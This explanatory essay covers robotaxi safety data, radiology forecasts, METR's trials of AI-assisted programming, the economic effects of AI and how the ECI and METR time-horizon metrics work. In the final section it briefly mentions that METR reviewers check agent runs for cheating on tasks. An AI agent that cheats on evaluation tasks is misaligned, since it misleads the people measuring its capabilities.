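Tesla is much further behind Waymo than the size of its fleet suggests. In November it had 1,507 vehicles on Texas's register of driverless cars, compared with Waymo's 1,321, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* notes that registered cars may not be carrying riders. Tesla's taxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September. They covered parts of six metropolitan areas and still needed a safety driver in the San Francisco area. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* also reports that customers' own cars may start driving unsupervised in the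 second quarter of 2027, though only inside Tesla's taxi zones. On 2 December Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* says it is unclear whether that includes supervised driving.

The best evidence on safety is about Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing death or serious injury over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had 3, and they also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than estimated for human drivers.

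The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, found a smaller advantage. In its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The gap varied widely between cities. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small.

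Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but that figure covers only crashes that injure someone, whereas the IIHS count includes many that hurt nobody. Waymo also raises the human crash rate to allow for unreported injuries, and adjusts it for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Those adjustments are reasonable, but they make the result depend on a model. The human rates leave out motorways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the average human driver on those roads, but the data can't show how safe they would be elsewhere.

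### Why it took longer

The main difficulty for self-driving cars has always been rare situations. A car that copes with 999 situations in 1,000 still fails often enough to need a person on hand, just as small error rates ruin long tasks. Brooks describes one such failure in November 2025, on a steep San Francisco street. A delivery truck was unloading a pallet that stuck out past its side, and an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze through. Brooks walked toward the car to make it back up. A human driver would have seen that the truck wasn't going to move and turned round. The Waymo eventually turned round too, and Brooks infers that a remote worker had told it where to go.

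Other failures appear only when a fleet is large. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote workers to confirm this first. That precaution had worked in smaller power outages. When the power failed across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars encountered more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo suspended the service and changed its software.

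Remote help also costs money. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's remote team helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 times per 100 rides and once every 206 miles. Brooks had repeated a common belief that the cars needed help every few miles. That rate looks far too high, although the California figure may leave out advice given to moving cars. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the need for helpers grew in proportion to the miles driven. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 a time for small jobs, such as closing a door a passenger left open. A taxi driver does all this work as part of the job, so removing the driver saves less than the driver's wage.

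#### How many miles would prove it safe?

Serious crashes are so rare that test drives reveal little about them. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do.

In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The probability of getting through one mile without a death was therefore R = 1 − 0.0000000109, and the probability of getting through n miles was R^n. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without killing anyone. To be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers, n must be large enough that a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

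R^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Google's fleet drove 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, and at that pace would have needed more than a thousand years.

Even a fleet with a death rate 80% below the human one could easily fail this test by bad luck, since it would have about a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet whose true death rate is only 20% below the human one needs to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same chance of demonstrating a 20% lower injury rate takes 161 million miles.

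Waymo has therefore driven far enough to make a strong case on injuries. It must have passed 275 million miles in July 2026. This doesn't settle the question of deaths, because the test requires a record with no deaths and Waymo's published category combines deaths with serious injuries.

Companies carried passengers before they had statistical proof of safety. Only a working service could supply the many miles that proof required, which favoured starting with a few cars and adding more as the record grew. Kalra and Paddock recommended roughly this, with pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in. The executives who promised national fleets within five years had left little time for such gradual expansion.

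#### Permits

Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said in a February 2026 interview, but progress is much slower in places that have no rules for driverless taxis (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026). California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties in August 2026, and the company said it would start service there gradually.

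Regulatory delays are hard to separate from technical ones, because regulators withhold permission partly for lack of safety evidence. Even with a permit, service can be interrupted. Waymo stopped using motorways for more than two months in mid-2026, and its ridership in California dipped.

### A threshold or a gradual build-out?

Driverless taxis have an obvious performance threshold, the point at which the company can remove the driver. Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix by the end of 2020, but its fast growth came later. In this table, the figures for 2023 and 2025 come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, those for May 2024 and March 2026 come from Oh's article *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, and the last figure comes from InsideEVs.

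| Date | Rides a week | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | about 5 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | about 5 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |
| November 2026 | over 500,000 | had not doubled |

The first three rows look like a take-off, but growth seems to have slowed in 2026. In 2025 eWeek extrapolated from the earlier growth and expected a million weekly rides by early 2026, but Waymo had reached only half that by March. In February Mawakana called the moment "an inflection point" and predicted more than a million by the end of the year. The published figure was still "over 500,000" in November. Waymo may be slow to update that number, but California's official data also show a slowdown. The state had about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than in April.

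A larger fleet explains much of the growth in Waymo's rides. Waymo had about 1,500 cars in May 2025, or roughly 170 weekly rides per car. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports at least 3,800 cars in September 2026, or a little over 130 weekly rides per car if the weekly total was just above 500,000. A surge in public enthusiasm would probably have made each car busier. In California, the share of miles driven with no rider rose from 41% to 48% in one quarter, perhaps because the fleet had grown faster than demand or because cars were preparing for new areas.

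Waymo has grown within its existing cities as well as by entering new ones, so "city by city" only partly describes its expansion. Brooks cites estimates of about 1,840 cars in Waymo's five cities in August 2025. Herger's figures put at least 3,100 in the same five a year later, and about 700 in all the newer ones, so nearly two-thirds of the additional cars went to cities that were already open. Service areas are also growing. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five existing markets within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

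Most likely, Waymo crossed a performance threshold some years ago that made a driverless business possible, and the supply of cars, depots, staff and permits has limited its growth since. Waymo's plans would test this. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* describes a target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. If the company gets the cars and rides grow in proportion, use could rise about fivefold without any jump in how well the cars drive.

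### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped create modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, although it might take ten.

Ten years later, radiologists are in demand. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year, 4% more than in 2024. Average pay was $520,000, up 48% since 2015, and vacancy rates were at a record high. Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses AI heavily, had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his remark. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about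 timing but not direction.

The narrower claim has held up better. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden compared ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, with screening supported by AI. The software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

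These percentages are shares of all cancers found at screening or in the interval before the next one. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant, so most of the gain came from finding more cancers at screening. Some of those may have been slow-growing tumours that would have caused no trouble for years. The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, and did not test AI on its own.

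#### One task in a larger job

Reading images is only one part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans, talking to patients and teaching. Most of the approved software is designed to detect one kind of problem in one kind of image, so a hospital would need many products to cover even the reading, and would still need someone to notice the problems that none of them covers.

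A large gain on one task can change the whole job only a little. As a rough calculation, if reading scans takes 36% of a radiologist's time and AI cuts that by 44%, the radiologist saves about 16% of the working week (0.36 × 0.44). A 19% increase in total workload would cancel the saving. Faster reading may cause such an increase, because doctors order more scans when results are quicker and cheaper.

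Even the 44% saving would not be achievable everywhere in the same way. Swedish screening normally uses two readers, so AI can replace the second while a doctor still reads every mammogram. American screening normally uses one, so to save as much, a hospital would have to let software clear some patients without a radiologist looking at their mammograms, and then decide who is liable for a missed cancer.

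Driving a taxi is closer to a single task than radiology is, which helps explain why Waymo could remove the driver while hospitals kept hiring radiologists. But part of the driver's job moved to remote staff, cleaners and gig workers.

### Who makes the predictions people hear

Perhaps practitioners in general were never so optimistic, and the public mainly heard from confident people with something to sell. The forecasts about self-driving cars give this explanation some support. In September 2016, a Ford vice president said that people who thought autonomous driving was decades away were "just wrong" (Amend, 2016, *Automated Tech on Fast Track, Industry Execs Say*). Ford was then promising self-driving cars by 2021. Tesla was selling self-driving software, and Brooks says customers bought it partly because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis.

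Some people in the industry were less certain. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project, said in March 2016 that estimates ran from three years to thirty and that the truth was "a bit of both". The machine-learning researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed that year had less of a commercial stake, and their median date for AI that could drive a truck better than a person was 2027. Driving a truck is a different task from running a taxi service, but 2027 is six years later than Ford's date and still hasn't passed.

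This can happen without anyone lying. If ten honest engineers give ten different dates, the earliest makes the best headline and attracts the most investment. People can also invest because they sincerely believe a forecast. MIT Technology Review thought the carmakers' forecasts were significant because established manufacturers had the most to lose by being wrong, and some of them did lose a great deal.

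Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. Hinton worked part-time for Google but had no radiology product to sell, and his mistake was to treat one task as the whole job. Independence from the industry did not guarantee accuracy either. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years early, though he objected that it relied on human help. In January 2026 he thought Tesla was years away from realistically deploying a taxi without a steering wheel. Tesla's Cybercab, which has none, began carrying the public in Austin that September, in small numbers.

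The predictions about driving and radiology are famous because they failed, so they can't show how often such predictions fail. Someone who picked competition mathematics and company revenue instead would conclude that forecasters are too cautious. A fair test needs a list of forecasts made before anyone knew the outcomes. The 2016 survey comes closest, and its milestone dates were too early about as often as they were too late.

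## Effects on work and the economy

Taxi driving and radiology are unusual because a mistake can kill someone. Most work that AI might change is desk work. Researchers measure AI's effect on desk work by letting people use it on some tasks, forbidding it on others and comparing the results. In the best-known trial of this kind, people worked more slowly when they used AI.

### Trials of AI-assisted work

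*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial METR ran in the first half of 2025. The sixteen participants were programmers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Each programmer listed real jobs the projects needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use generative AI on each job. When AI was allowed, the programmer could use any AI tool or none.

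The programmers worked on 246 jobs, which took about two hours each. They usually used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Jobs took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning who had read a description of the study predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. Uplift is the amount of work a person gets done with AI divided by the amount they get done in the same time without it. The programmers expected an uplift of 1.32 and got 0.84.

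The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the trial had so few people, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. It is more certain that the programmers misjudged the effect, because the 20% saving they thought they had made is far outside that interval. Much of the evidence about AI at work, including most of the uplift figures from staff at AI companies, comes from people's own estimates of how much it helps them. METR's trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

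Most earlier studies of programming had found gains. Becker and colleagues cite one that found a 56% speed-up, but its participants wrote a very basic web server, a standard exercise that probably resembles much of the model's training data. Other studies of real work found that output rose by 14% to 51%, but they measured it in lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests (changes submitted for review). AI can raise all of these by making code wordier or by splitting one job into several. METR avoided this problem by fixing the list of jobs before randomly choosing which ones allowed AI.

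Gains also appear outside programming. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during chats with customers. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. They reported in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025 that agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled agents gained the most. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

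METR's programmers were more like those best agents than like the beginners. After five years on a project, they could often make a change faster than they could explain it to a model and check the result. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, among them the programmers' familiarity with their projects and the projects' unwritten rules, which the AI didn't know. The projects also had high standards, so code that merely worked was not good enough.

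#### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole job instead of suggesting pieces of it. METR (2026) published the results in February. A minus sign in the table means jobs took less time with AI.

| | First trial | Follow-up, returning programmers | Follow-up, new programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
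| Programmers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so the follow-up can't rule out that AI made no difference. METR calls the data very weak evidence about the size of any gain, because many of the people and tasks best suited to AI were missing. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had chosen not to submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One told METR they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. The lower pay probably also discouraged some people from taking part.

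METR therefore thinks the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates, and that programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than they had a year before. Both conclusions seem right, since the missing jobs were ones on which programmers expected AI to help most. No one knows how much larger the saving was, because programmers often started a second job while an agent worked on the first and found it hard to say how long each had taken.

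#### From faster programmers to faster companies

When programmers write code faster, their company doesn't necessarily ship software faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that the analytics company Faros AI gathered from 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. In May 2026 the programmers' individual gains were holding up, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per programmer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. The data don't come from a randomised experiment, and Faros sells software for finding such bottlenecks. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if AI speeds up writing code and leaves people to check it.

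As in radiology, a task's share of the job limits how much time AI can save, even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of a programmer's week. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, it frees 27% of the week, and a hundredfold speedup raises that only to 29.7%. Beyond a certain point, a better code-writing model saves little more time unless it also takes over other parts of the job. A few extra hours of review can also cancel much of the saving.

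### How much people use AI

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that such numbers measure deployment, meaning how many people can reach a product, and are weak evidence of diffusion, which depends on how long people use it and for what. Almost a year after reasoning models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

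The share of working hours spent using AI is a better guide to its economic importance than the share of people who use it. Narayanan, in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, put the share of American adults using generative AI at 40%, but the share of all working hours in which it was used at only 0.5% to 3.5%. If AI made each of those hours a quarter more productive, economy-wide output per hour would rise by between 0.1% and 0.9%. The figures date from 2024, and use has certainly grown since, but at that time AI could have had almost no visible effect on national productivity despite being widely used.

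AI is used most heavily in programming. According to METR, by early 2026 Claude Code alone wrote about 4% of commits on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, a year after Anthropic released it.

Revenue has grown quickly too. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had revenue of $30.4 billion a year, nearly five times as much as a year before. But that is only about 0.1% of American gross domestic product (GDP), even including sales to customers in other countries. AI companies can therefore multiply their sales without changing national statistics much. Their customers may gain more than they pay, in which case the benefit should eventually show up as higher output elsewhere.

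### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked five groups to forecast the American economy, assuming whatever pace of AI progress they thought likely. The median respondent in every group, from academic economists to the general public, expected annual GDP growth of 2.5%. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run, according to the Chicago Fed's page for the paper (2026). An extra half a point a year would leave the economy about 2.5% larger after five years, a substantial but not transformative gain.

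The economists made this forecast even though they thought large advances in AI were likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, reports that the 69 economists gave a 47% chance to a "moderate" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes high-quality novels, runs laboratories with some supervision and completes coding tasks that would take a person five days. They gave another 14% to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms every software engineer, runs companies as well as a competent chief executive and controls robots that do nearly all household and factory work.

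Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year. The last decade in which the United States grew faster than that was 1992 to 2001. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. The economists attributed about half of the fall by 2050, or 10 million jobs, to AI. They were very unsure of these numbers, and their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

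Part of the moderate scenario has arrived early. The economists were forecasting for 2030, and they finished answering only in February 2026. Ethan Mollick's *The twilight of the chatbots* describes a test by Epoch AI in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours and built a software package that would have taken a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. The computing cost $251. At the $150 an hour that METR paid its first group of programmers, and with a 40-hour week, the engineer would cost between $12,000 and $102,000. One package doesn't show that AI can do every five-day coding task, and someone still had to specify the package and judge the result.

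Nobody can yet check the economic half of their forecast. It will be hard to check even in 2030, since growth can easily move by half a percentage point for reasons unrelated to AI. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would exist.

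### Slow diffusion

The economists gave several reasons for expecting both very capable AI and fairly ordinary growth. Some noted that electricity, cars and personal computers were in wide use for decades before productivity improved. Others pointed to the years it takes to build power stations and data centres, or to sectors where output depends on human labour that AI can't replace.

Narayanan and Kapoor had made a broader version of this argument in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply a small effect. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method such as the language model, turning it into products, and getting people and firms to adopt them. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect AI's transformative effects to take decades.

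Narayanan and Kapoor's later guide distinguishes between individuals learning to use a tool, which happens slowly but fairly predictably, and changes to organisations and laws, which may be needed but might never happen. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it. They add that earlier software already made much of the available savings in office work, and that the steps that are still slow are usually slow because of regulation or other outside constraints. In law, they think AI may just lead to an arms race in which both sides do more work and neither is better off.

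By November 2026 they were conceding more about the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They would treat this as a reason to look for faster ways of testing drugs, and they criticise people who end the discussion once they have found a bottleneck.

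The same essay describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. That is a claim about what AI can do, so the leading advocates of slow diffusion now accept part of the rival explanation.

The theory that AI diffuses slowly is hard to refute within a year or two. When the *AI 2027* team asked what 2027 would be like, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. They also warned readers not to change their minds about the theory because of one disappointing or impressive model, since the theory is about AI's effects, not its capability. But in his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI starting to improve itself.

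### A missing ability

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, thinks large companies haven't rebuilt their work around AI because of the models' limits, not stodgy management. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described spending more than a hundred hours on AI tools for producing the podcast. The models tidied transcripts, picked clips to post and helped to write essays. Patel scored them 5 out of 10 at these tasks, which was impressive but not enough to replace anyone.

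Patel thought the models fell short because they didn't improve with practice. A human editor notices what the audience likes, works out why something failed and gets better over several months. A model may pick up a user's taste during a session, but it loses this when the session ends. Patel compares this to teaching saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes about what went wrong. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

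Patel predicted that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that white-collar jobs would be automated within five years even if progress stalled. Patel also gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing people for invoices, and that it could learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

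Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) rejects the slow-diffusion explanation as "cope". Its main argument, taken from Steven Byrnes, is that skilled and enterprising immigrants can start work straight away, without waiting for the economy to reorganise. An AI with the same abilities should be even easier to take on, because it could read a company's files in minutes, and a firm that liked one copy could start up another. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel argues that firms would be paying trillions for AI if it could do the same work. Patel put the AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below that level. Revenue of $30.4 billion was actually closer to three orders of magnitude below, but that gap still needs explaining.

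Patel's comparison with immigrants works best for jobs that don't require a licence. A foreign doctor, however skilled, often can't practise until a licensing body agrees, and the same is true in several other professions.

Others doubted that the lack of continual learning was the main obstacle. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that a little extra training would probably fix the models' failures on the podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet made an easy-to-use product that does this. If so, Patel's frustration was partly due to slow diffusion. Greenblatt also thought that software agents usually failed because they got confused or acted badly, and rarely because they couldn't learn. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel discusses the possibility that models won't need to change permanently. If a model could keep six months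 of work in its context, it might learn a job the way it now follows a conversation.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shared some of Patel's doubts. In an October 2025 interview with Patel titled "AGI is still a decade away", he listed continual learning among the things that agents still lacked. Two months later, he tried the newest coding agents and wrote that the profession of programming was "being dramatically refactored". Twyman quotes this passage in *Daily AI Report from D.C* and presents it as a reversal, but Karpathy could hold both views, because coding agents can transform programming years before AI can do every other kind of office work.

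Patel now expects AI to overcome its learning limitations much sooner. In December 2025, Patel thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. By November 2026, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, while still maintaining that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

### Coding agents and the two explanations

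If slow diffusion is the main constraint, a better model should change little for some years, because people and organisations still have to adapt. If the main constraint is instead an ability that AI lacks, use should surge for tasks that don't require that ability and stall for those that do, even where there are no other barriers to adoption.

Programming seems at first to be evidence against slow diffusion. Within about a year, coding agents were producing a noticeable share of the world's shared code, and METR was struggling to find programmers who would do half their work without them. A defender of slow diffusion could fairly answer that programming is a special case, because individual programmers can often start using an agent without waiting for a regulator or a customer, automated tests catch many of the agent's errors, and a bad change is easy to undo. Faros found the strain in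 code review, which involves other people.

The missing-ability explanation accounts better for the speed. Much of what a newcomer to a software project needs to know is in the code itself, so an agent that starts every session fresh loses less than it would in most jobs. Patel was already treating coding as an exception in December 2025. But the explanation does not easily account for METR's returning programmers, who probably went from losing time to saving it within a year, although no one had solved continual learning. Better agents seem to have made up for part of the missing ability.

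Revenue also counts against one of Patel's best-known lines, that models get more useful only "at the rate the long timelines people predict". Revenue exceeded forecasts in 2025, while coding scores fell short of them. But Patel also expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without the automation of all knowledge work. Starting from $30.4 billion, the three companies would pass $100 billion in the autumn of 2027 even if their growth slowed to one doubling a year. Fast revenue growth alone therefore can't show that models have gained the ability they were missing.

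Cases with only one of the two obstacles are more informative. Patel's podcast had an enthusiastic owner, no regulator and no procurement department, but AI still couldn't replace its editors. Organisational delay explains very little of that failure, unless Greenblatt is right about the missing product. In clinical trials the obstacle is reversed, because even a perfect drug-designing AI would have to wait for patients to take the drug and doctors to observe the results. Ability seems to be the tighter limit in lightly regulated office work, and institutions the tighter limit in medicine, law and transport.

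#### Crossing a performance threshold

A performance threshold would explain how the same programmers could go from losing time with AI to saving time. Suppose a job takes T minutes by hand, instructing the AI and checking its work takes c minutes, and the AI succeeds with probability p. If the AI fails, the programmer does the job by hand. The average time with AI is then c + (1 − p)T, which is less than T only if p exceeds c/T.

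For a job of 60 minutes with 30 minutes of instructing and checking, the break-even point is a success rate of 50%:

| AI's success rate | Average time with AI | Compared with 60 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 66 minutes | 10% slower |
| 60% | 54 minutes | 10% faster |
| 80% | 42 minutes | 30% faster |

The AI changes gradually in this table, but a sensible programmer would not use it in the first row and would use it constantly in the last. The break-even success rate also drops as jobs get longer, provided that checking doesn't grow in proportion. On a ten-hour job that needs one hour of instructing and checking, AI saves time on average if it succeeds more than one time in ten. An agent that can attempt long jobs may therefore be worth using even while it fails at most of them. However, Faros's figures suggest that checking does grow, which is a reason for caution.

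The calculation assumes that people can tell whether they are saving time. METR's first group couldn't, since they chose to use AI when they were free to ignore it on any job, and still believed afterwards that it had helped. Programmers' refusal to work without agents is therefore only moderate evidence that they benefit, though it is good evidence that they believe they do. The same caution applies to revenue, but a firm renewing a large contract has usually had more time to notice a mistake than a programmer finishing a two-hour job.

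#### Where agents have not taken off

Outside programming, how much progress AI appears to have made depends on what the test measures. The best score on OSWorld, the benchmark of simple office chores, roughly tripled during 2025, but in June 2026 Patel was asking why progress on computer use had been so slow. One reason is that short chores are very different from a week of tax preparation. Patel adds that agents are harder to train on computer use than on coding. To train an agent to code, a company can give a thousand copies of it the same project and let each try a different approach. It can't send a thousand copies through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would block them. The company first has to build imitations of Amazon, Gmail and Slack, which takes a lot of human labour.

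If Patel is right that the delay comes from having to build practice environments, computer use could improve quickly once the companies have enough of them. Open-ended work may be harder. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes an experiment that gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to tackle the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The papers' original authors then graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, though two papers are a very small sample. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, looked at more unusual tests, including a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin (2026) concludes that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and counts the gap between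 clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting advanced AI.

Measuring that gap will get harder in the occupations where AI succeeds. METR has considered assigning each programmer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, so that nobody could withhold particular tasks from the study. But the programmers who rely on AI most would be the most likely to refuse to work without it.

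## Measured capability over time

Few tests of AI stay useful long enough to show a trend. On a typical benchmark, early models score close to zero, and a few years later the best models score so close to 100% that the test is useless for comparing them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes, avoids this problem by combining dozens of benchmarks into one score. METR's time horizon avoids it by including tasks that take people from a few seconds to many hours.

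### How the two measures work

ECI uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability, θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty, b. The model's expected score depends on the gap between them:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of ability raises the score to 73%, two to 88%, three to 95% and four to 98%. Equal gains in ability therefore add less and less to the score, which is why progress on any single benchmark eventually seems to stop. Epoch AI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has 130 points on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5,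 from August 2025, has 150.

METR starts by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it then averages the times of those who succeeded. An AI agent tries each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated. METR then fits a curve to the results:

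p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon at 50% success, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) solves the formula for the horizon at other success rates. At 80%, the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so if the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, β is about 0.86.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't imply even odds on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

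The two formulas have the same structure. The logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1 − p), is a(θ − b) for ECI and β(ln h − ln t) for METR. So ln h corresponds to ability and ln t to difficulty. If ability rises by the same amount every year, ln h does too, and h grows by the same factor every year. A straight line on ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and an upward bend to superexponential growth.

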